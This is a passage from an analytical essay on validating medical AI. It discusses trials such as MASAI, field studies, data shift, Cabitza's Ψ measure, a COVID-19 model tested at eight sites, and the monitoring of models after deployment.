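Breast-screening researchers have tried both arrangements with real patients. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the Swedish MASAI trial used software to sort examinations before radiologists read them and to support the reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI results. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Both arrangements compared well with conventional reading, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show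 which order is better.

### What happened in clinics

Cabitza and Zeitoun used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease to illustrate the gap between kinds of validity. It had proved accurate on clear photographs of the retina, but in 2019 researchers were struggling to make it work with poorer images in India. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of the system in 11 Thai clinics, based on observation and interviews. Nurses often had to photograph eyes in rooms they could not darken, and the system rejected about a fifth of some 1,800 images. Slow internet connections delayed results. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long journey to a hospital.

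Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published much more encouraging clinical results from the Thai programme in 2022. Among 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, the system detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening disease, against 85 per cent for the retina specialists who checked the images. Specificity was about 95 per cent for both. The field study is therefore poor evidence that the system failed, and better evidence of the burdens that accuracy figures leave out, such as the hours nurses spent on retakes and the journeys patients made.

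Few studies have tested whether AI decision support is workable in a real clinic. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 papers on putting such tools into practice, most from 2022 and 2023. Twenty-two reported what clinicians and others thought of the tools, and only three ran a test of this kind.

One of the three studies was in a Canadian emergency department, where patients entered their symptoms on a tablet and software prepared a medical history for the doctor. The software could not exchange data with the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print the histories and did not always deliver them. It also worked poorly for patients with several complaints, who were the majority. Only about 30 per cent of physicians adopted it, and later adjustments did not raise adoption. The second study tested a tool for diabetes care in three clinics. Staff felt that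 care was better coordinated afterwards, but only 14 per cent of users would recommend the tool, often because they found its suggestions inadequate.

The third pilot had better results. It tested a phone app for suspicious skin marks with 50 patients, of whom 42 completed the assessment. General practitioners never changed their working diagnosis because of the app, though they sometimes changed the treatment. Of the patients with a harmless mark and a low-risk rating, 54 per cent said they would cancel their appointment, so the app could reduce visits even without improving doctors' diagnoses.

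Three pilots are too few to estimate a failure rate. Peek and colleagues also excluded studies that measured only health outcomes, where many successes would appear. Their review mainly shows that researchers ask clinicians about AI far more often than they observe clinicians using it.

Wilson, Natali and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after surveying 405 papers. They distinguish "bench" studies, which test an algorithm in idealised conditions, from "situated" studies, which test the human and the machine together in conditions closer to a real workplace. They found comparatively few prospective situated studies. Running software in "shadow mode", on live cases but with its output hidden from staff, provides fresh data but doesn't test how staff and software perform together. In their later study of Welsh emergency dispatchers, Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier dispatch algorithm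 that had impressive accuracy figures but did not improve decisions when an emergency service used it.

The 2025 paper proposes eight dimensions for describing how people and software combine. They cover who takes part, who has control, how far their tasks overlap, when each contributes, how available the relevant information is, how much of it they share, what influences the inputs, and how the outputs represent the decision. A doctor might, for example, mark a heart operation as an emergency because the budget for routine referrals has run out. Software that takes "emergency" literally would misjudge the patient, and a bench study that used the same referral forms would probably miss the problem. The dimensions give designers useful questions to ask, but Wilson, Natali and colleagues have not yet shown that the answers predict which systems will succeed.

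### When deployed AI helps

The MASAI trial is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of Cabitza. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme either to AI-supported reading or to the standard system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Sánchez's summary, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

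Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether the gain had a downside. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reports that the trial allowed a margin of 20 per cent, so the upper limit of 1.18 falls just inside it. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

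The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but Coiera's warning about harmless thyroid cancers applies here too until researchers have longer follow-up. The value of the saved work is also uncertain, because it depends on how hospitals use the time. AJMC (2026), an American health-care news site, quotes Gommers as saying that radiologists could turn to other tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

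These results refute the idea that accurate AI generally fails in clinics. They do not refute the sociotechnical view, because MASAI tested software, radiologists and a new division of labour together, and the trial does not show how much each contributed. Conditions were also favourable, since the task was narrow, a radiologist could check a marked area quickly, and the screening programme already had a routine for reading and recall. An older generation of computer-aided mammography, which Cabitza and Zeitoun discuss, had shown no significant benefit over unaided reading. But the newer software is different, so the better results in MASAI cannot be attributed to the workflow alone.

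Sánchez also describes a trial that lacked good conditions. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and those who could use GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 per cent, against 74 for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why doctors with access to GPT-4 scored so far below it, and access may have helped them modestly. Even so, the result is hard to explain if a tool's value depends only on the model.

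The sociotechnical view could become impossible to refute if every success is attributed to the right conditions and every failure to the wrong ones. A fair test would keep the model fixed and vary the workflow across many hospitals. If patients benefited about equally everywhere, the view would lose most of its practical importance. The panel's paper cites two non-randomised studies in which AI-supported reading raised cancer detection by 17 and 18 per cent, so some of the benefit seems to carry over from one programme to another.

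### Is ecological validity too broad to measure?

Cabitza and Zeitoun name an international standard for each of the other three kinds of validity, but for ecological validity they write "Not yet". Ecological validity covers health, workload, skills, careers, pay and cost, and a critic could object that no hospital could measure all of these. A system may also do well on some and badly on others, and there is no agreed way to combine the results.

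Colonoscopy shows why the breadth is still worth having. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A study at four Polish centres found that the detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI came into routine use. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients might explain the fall. If doctors did lose skill, a hospital that measured only AI-assisted procedures would miss it.

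Cabitza and Zeitoun suggest comparing teams that use the AI with teams in the same setting that do not, on performance, patient outcomes and practical measures such as satisfaction. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) also argues for realistic studies, because measures of trust, reliance and task accuracy miss other kinds of value for clinicians. Reinmund and colleagues' framework lists specific problems for evaluators to look for, including extra data entry and output that never reaches the person making the decision. Cabitza has recently drawn attention to early signs of harm to staff. *Digital health and the importance of sentinel signals* (2026), an FBK piece written with him, lists mental fatigue, stress from opaque decisions and the unauthorised use of unvalidated tools.

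None of these proposals yields a single score, so a regulator could not set a pass mark for ecological validity as it can for sensitivity. A hospital can still choose a few measures before it installs a system. For the postpartum depression tool, the hospital might track how many women get timely treatment, how many minutes midwives spend on each alert and how many women decline to answer questions about their mood. If more women get timely treatment but more also decline to answer, the hospital will have to weigh one result against the other.

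## Data shift and validation after deployment

A model can get worse after a hospital installs it, even if nobody changes the software. One reason is "the drift of practices", the gradual change in clinical habits. Cabitza and colleagues warned in 2020 that this drift would reopen the data gap in hospitals without good governance. Drift is one form of data shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use.

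### How data shift

Two hospitals' patients may differ in age, in how ill they are when they arrive, or in how common a disease is among them. The hospitals may use different equipment or record the same thing differently. All of this can also change over time within a single hospital. A new treatment or a new definition of a disease may change what the same measurements imply, which computer scientists call concept drift.

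A change in how common a disease is can make a test's positive results less reliable, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a clinic uses a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity on 1,000 people, 20 per cent of whom have the disease. It flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are not, so 180 of 260 flags, or 69 per cent, are correct. A second clinic also tests 1,000 people, but only 2 per cent have the disease. The test flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not, so only 18 of 116 flags, or 16 per cent, are correct.

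If software from the first clinic reports a 69 per cent risk for everyone it flags, that figure will be far too high at the second. The software is poorly calibrated there, meaning that its predicted risks don't match how often the disease occurs. The second clinic can correct this if it knows how common the disease is. The odds of disease are 1 to 4 at the first clinic and 1 to 49 at the second, which is 12.25 times lower. Dividing the odds behind a 69 per cent risk (2.25 to 1) by 12.25 gives 0.18 to 1, or 16 per cent. Coiera's advice to recalibrate models for new populations works well here.

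Other shifts change sensitivity and specificity themselves. If the second clinic's patients have milder disease, the test will probably miss more of them. A blood analyser that reads slightly high will push more people over the cut-off, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Correcting for disease frequency fixes neither problem. Shifts in frequency and severity often occur together, because places with less disease tend to see milder cases too.

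A sepsis model made by Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, is a well-known example of a model that performed worse at a new site. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC in Michigan was 0.63. The model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases with a specificity of 83 per cent. Because only 7 per cent of stays involved sepsis, 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Data shift may not explain the whole gap, since the result also depends on how researchers define sepsis and its onset.

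The pandemic caused a clearer data shift. In its first weeks, sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent across 24 American hospitals, even though they had 35 per cent fewer patients. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised its sepsis model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

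### Measuring how different two datasets are

External validation means testing a model on data collected independently of its training data, in other places or conditions. A good result is more impressive if the new patients differ from the old ones, so Cabitza wants researchers to measure the difference. In *As if sand were stone*, he, Campagner and Sconfienza proposed the "degree of correspondence", written Ψ, which they calculate in four steps:

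1. Measure how far apart the patients in the training data are from one another, across all their recorded characteristics.
2. Find the training patient most like each new patient, and put the new patient in that patient's place.
3. Measure the distances again, and see how much their overall pattern has changed.
4. Reshuffle the data many times to see how often chance alone produces a change at least as large. That proportion is Ψ.

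A low Ψ means the new patients disturb the pattern more than chance would. The 2020 study suggests using Ψ to choose a demanding test set, to warn a doctor that a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, and to compare recent patients with the original ones after the model is deployed. In the last case, a low value could also mean the model's advice has changed how doctors treat patients.

Ψ is a p-value, which makes it a poor measure of similarity. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if two datasets come from the same population, but the 2020 study describes Ψ as the probability that they do. For datasets that do come from the same population, a p-value should average about 0.5 rather than 1. It also depends on sample size, because a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. And since Ψ compares patients' characteristics,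 it can miss concept drift, where similar characteristics come to indicate something different.

### One COVID-19 model in eight places

In *The Importance of Being External*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2021) built a two-step validation procedure around Ψ. They tried it on a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from routine blood tests and was trained on 1,736 cases from two Milan hospitals in spring 2020.

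In the first step, which needs no outside data, the team split the training data at random 100 times and checked whether the model did better when the test patients were more like the training patients. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The correlation between similarity (Ψ) and balanced accuracy was 0.38, which they call moderate. But the slope was only 0.03, so moving from the lowest possible Ψ to the highest would raise balanced accuracy by about three percentage points. Ψ averaged 0.43 across the random splits, close to the average expected of a p-value when all the data come from one source.

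Splitting the data by hospital made more difference. San Raffaele was treating large numbers of COVID-19 patients, while most patients at Galeazzi, an orthopaedic hospital, had other problems, mainly injuries. The Galeazzi patients had a Ψ of only 0.1 against the rest, and the model's accuracy was 70 per cent on them, compared with 82 per cent on San Raffaele's patients from May 2020. In *Sharing reliable information worldwide*, a position paper on public health, Pennestrì, Cabitza and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that models trained at a COVID-19 centre and at an orthopaedic hospital less than 20 kilometres away may give significantly different predictions. A hospital therefore cannot assume that validation at a neighbouring hospital applies to its own patients.

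The second step tests the model on outside datasets, of which the team had eight.

| Source of test data | Patients | Infected | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desio, Italy, spring 2020 | 337 | 48% | 91% | 89% | 0.97 | 0.439 |
| Bergamo, Italy, spring 2020 | 249 | 42% | 84% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.445 |
| San Raffaele, Milan, November 2020 | 224 | 53% | 85% | 77% | 0.89 | 0.447 |
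| Cartagena, Spain, October 2020 | 120 | 65% | 60% | 81% | 0.66 | 0.315 |
| Fleury clinics, Brazil, early 2020 | 1,301 | 27% | 29% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.341 |
| Albert Einstein hospital, São Paulo, early 2020 | 2,335 | 16% | 31% | 97% | 0.83 | 0.444 |
| Sírio-Libanês hospital, São Paulo, early 2020 | 345 | 97% | 37% | 91% | 0.80 | 0.348 |
| Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, early 2021 | 400 | 50% | 66% | 90% | 0.87 | 0.323 |

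Six of the eight external AUCs were above the 0.76 that the model had scored in internal testing, although external results are usually worse. Sensitivity was much less stable. In Brazil the model missed about two-thirds of infected patients, possibly in part because all three Brazilian datasets lacked one of its inputs, whether the patient had suspicious symptoms. The Ethiopian result is also hard to interpret, because the data had no ages for any of the uninfected patients.

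Cabitza and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.74) between Ψ and AUC across the eight datasets. But although Bergamo and the Albert Einstein hospital had almost the same Ψ, sensitivity was 84 per cent at one and 31 per cent at the other. A hospital that relied on Ψ alone would have expected similar results.

The procedure also checks whether each dataset is large enough. For AUC it uses a formula for the standard error, where C is the AUC, n the number of patients and φ the proportion who have the disease:

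SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (n/2 − 1)(1 − C)/(2 − C) + (n/2 − 1)C/(1 + C)] / [n²φ(1 − φ)]

The Spanish dataset was too small by this standard. The formula gives a standard error of 0.052 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.76, so the apparent failure in Spain could be partly due to chance.

The team concluded that the model "can be considered externally validated" because on each measure at least one sufficiently different dataset gave an acceptable result. That rule is too lenient, because testing on more datasets makes it more likely that one will give a pass, even if the model fails on the others. The spread of results in the table is more useful to a hospital considering the model.

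### How rarely researchers test elsewhere

Cabitza and Zeitoun cited a 2018 count in which only 31 of 516 studies of AI for medical images (6 per cent) included external validation. Cabitza and Campagner (2021), in *The need to separate the wheat from the chaff in medical informatics*, tried to improve this with a 30-item checklist for authors and reviewers at the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*. It covers six phases of a project, from understanding the problem to deployment. Authors state whether they have addressed each item, and reviewers can ask for minor or major revisions.

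Several checklist items deal with data shift. Authors should report calibration, choose an internal test set as different as possible from the training data, and describe any plans to monitor and update the model. They should also state whether anyone has validated the model externally, and explain the result if it performed as well on external data as on internal data, as the COVID-19 model did. The checklist does not require external validation for publication.

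In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) proposed that specialist journals accept only studies that include external validation. They had searched nine leading medical informatics journals for 2010 to 2023 and found 6,459 articles on machine learning. Of these, 239 (3.7 per cent) reported external validation, only 17 dealt with uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far to trust a result, and one did both.

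These figures probably understate good practice, because Marconi and Cabitza counted articles by searching titles, abstracts and keywords. Their search would miss a study that tested its model in another hospital but described the test only in the main text, or one that gave confidence intervals without using a phrase such as "uncertainty quantification". The total also includes articles with no model to validate. The trend is more encouraging than the average, since 232 of the 239 articles appeared in the last five years of the period.

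A model that quantifies its uncertainty still needs to be tested elsewhere. Marconi and Cabitza recommend conformal prediction, which gives a doctor a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, with the set large enough to include the right answer in, for example, 95 per cent of cases. The standard guarantee requires new patients to resemble those used to set the method up, so it may not hold after data shift. Marconi and Cabitza acknowledge a similar limit for confidence intervals, which reflect how many patients researchers tested but give little indication of whether those patients were representative.

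### The 2026 editorial

In June 2026, Cabitza, Giuseppe Jurman, Filippo Molinari and Riccardo Bellazzi brought these criticisms together in an editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*. They argue that the weakness of medical AI is "not only translational, regulatory, or infrastructural, but methodological", and they describe six flaws in how researchers develop and test models.

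The editorial begins with Cabitza's long-standing complaint that developers treat uncertain labels as objective. It recommends using several raters, post-mortem diagnoses where they exist, and models that represent uncertainty openly. It adds that researchers who want realistic clinical data should not expect clean labels.

The editorial also shares Coiera's objection that AUC covers cut-offs no clinic would use, and adds that the choice of cut-off reflects how doctors weigh a missed case against a false alarm. Cabitza and his coauthors want developers to judge models within the range doctors would use, for instance by "net benefit", which is the proportion of all patients whom the model flags correctly minus the proportion it flags wrongly, the second weighted by the odds at the chosen threshold. In the 2 per cent clinic above, these proportions are 0.018 and 0.098. If doctors would act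 at a risk of 10 per cent or more, the weight is 1/9 and the net benefit is about 0.007. If they would act only at a risk of 20 per cent or more, the weight is 1/4 and the net benefit is about −0.007, so they would do better to ignore the test.

The editorial calls it misleading to evaluate models on overall AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, also recommend calibration plots and a measure such as net benefit, but they keep AUC among the essential measures. The COVID-19 results support keeping it. At the Albert Einstein hospital, the model's sensitivity was only 31 per cent, but its AUC of 0.83 shows that it still ranked patients fairly well, so a lower cut-off might have made it usable.

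The third criticism is that researchers rely on measures that change with disease frequency or are calculated at an arbitrary cut-off of 0.5. The editorial recommends reporting results for several plausible disease frequencies and checking calibration near the thresholds doctors use. This is sensible, but the editorial's description of calibration as "a more robust and transportable property" is doubtful. In the two-clinic example, calibration fails while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A 2017 study of acute kidney injury by Sharon Davis and colleagues, which the editorial cites, found that models continued to rank patients well over several years while their calibration deteriorated.

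Fourth, researchers often report a single figure to two or three decimal places without a confidence interval, then declare one model better than another. The Spanish COVID-19 result shows how wide such an interval can be.

The last two flaws concern place and time. Many researchers test a model on held-back data from the same population, or on similar patients from a later period. The editorial treats these results as upper limits on how well the model will perform elsewhere. It also criticises developers for assuming that a model's accuracy will last, and calls for tests on later data, recalibration and continuous monitoring. Results on later patients from the same hospital, such as San Raffaele's from November 2020, are therefore useful evidence about drift but weak evidence of how a model will perform at other hospitals.

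The editorial calls on leading journals to require external validation on large independent datasets, tests across varied settings and patient groups, and full reporting of calibration and uncertainty. It also calls on vendors to be more transparent. It relies on earlier studies rather than new data, and gives no count of flawed models to justify the "almost all" in its title. These studies support a weaker claim, that the faults are common enough for a hospital to distrust a published accuracy figure until it has checked how the researchers obtained it.

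The editorial partly revises the 2020 account. The earlier paper attributed the poor performance of "technically sound systems" in real settings mainly to the last mile. The editorial questions whether many of those systems were sound to begin with. The 2020 account already covers poor labels, as part of the hiatus of machine experience, and change over time, in its warning about drift. But a badly chosen threshold or a missing confidence interval belongs to neither hiatus. These are mistakes in what Coiera calls the middle mile, where developers build and test algorithms. The two hiatuses still help explain why a sound model fails, but a hospital first has to establish that the model is sound.

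### Who should keep testing, and at what cost?

Even if a model tests well at many hospitals, the next one may have different patients. Cabitza and his coauthors acknowledged this problem in 2021, when they wrote that external validation "cannot guarantee reliability per se". They noted that the COVID-19 model would have seemed a clear success if they had used only the Bergamo data, but not if they had used only the Spanish data. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) went further in their article *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*.

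The two positions are compatible. When a hospital tests a bought model on its own patients, it is doing external validation, because the model wasn't trained on them. Results from other hospitals still help it decide whether the model is worth testing locally. A model that has failed in five of six hospitals probably isn't. Even if the model has worked in all six, the hospital still needs to check it locally before staff rely on it.

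Medical AI has to be checked after installation as well as before. Cabitza and Zeitoun called for this in 2019, using the existing term "technovigilance". The idea is based on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after approval. They point out that drug monitoring improved mostly in response to accidents, and argue that AI monitoring need not wait for them. They recognise that the comparison is imperfect, because a drug stays the same while an algorithm's inputs change with its surroundings. Monitoring must therefore cover declining accuracy as well as injuries. Declining accuracy is harder to detect when the predicted outcome takes months to appear, or when staff prevent it by acting on the algorithm's warning.

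Small hospitals may struggle to do this. Marconi and Cabitza argue that external validation need not be expensive. They say past records will do, one independent site can be enough and even 100 cases can be informative. But elsewhere in the article they cite a minimum of about 100 "events", meaning patients who have the outcome. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a hospital needs 5,000 records to find 100 events, and somebody must check the labels.

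Monitoring raises the same problem every year. Suppose a maternity unit has 500 births a year, and 50 of the women develop depression. If the sensitivity of the unit's model falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the model will detect on average 40 of these women instead of 45. If the unit investigates whenever the model detects 40 or fewer, it will raise a false alarm in about 2 per cent of years when sensitivity is still 90 per cent, but it will notice the decline only 56 per cent of the time. A unit ten times larger would almost certainly notice it.

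Some warning signs are easier to monitor because tracking them doesn't require diagnoses. A hospital can count missing fields and alerts each week, which would have revealed the absent symptoms in the Brazilian data and the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020. These counts would not reveal a model that raises the usual number of alerts for the wrong patients. To detect that problem, small hospitals could pool their results with others that use the same model, although a good average across the group could hide a decline at one of them.
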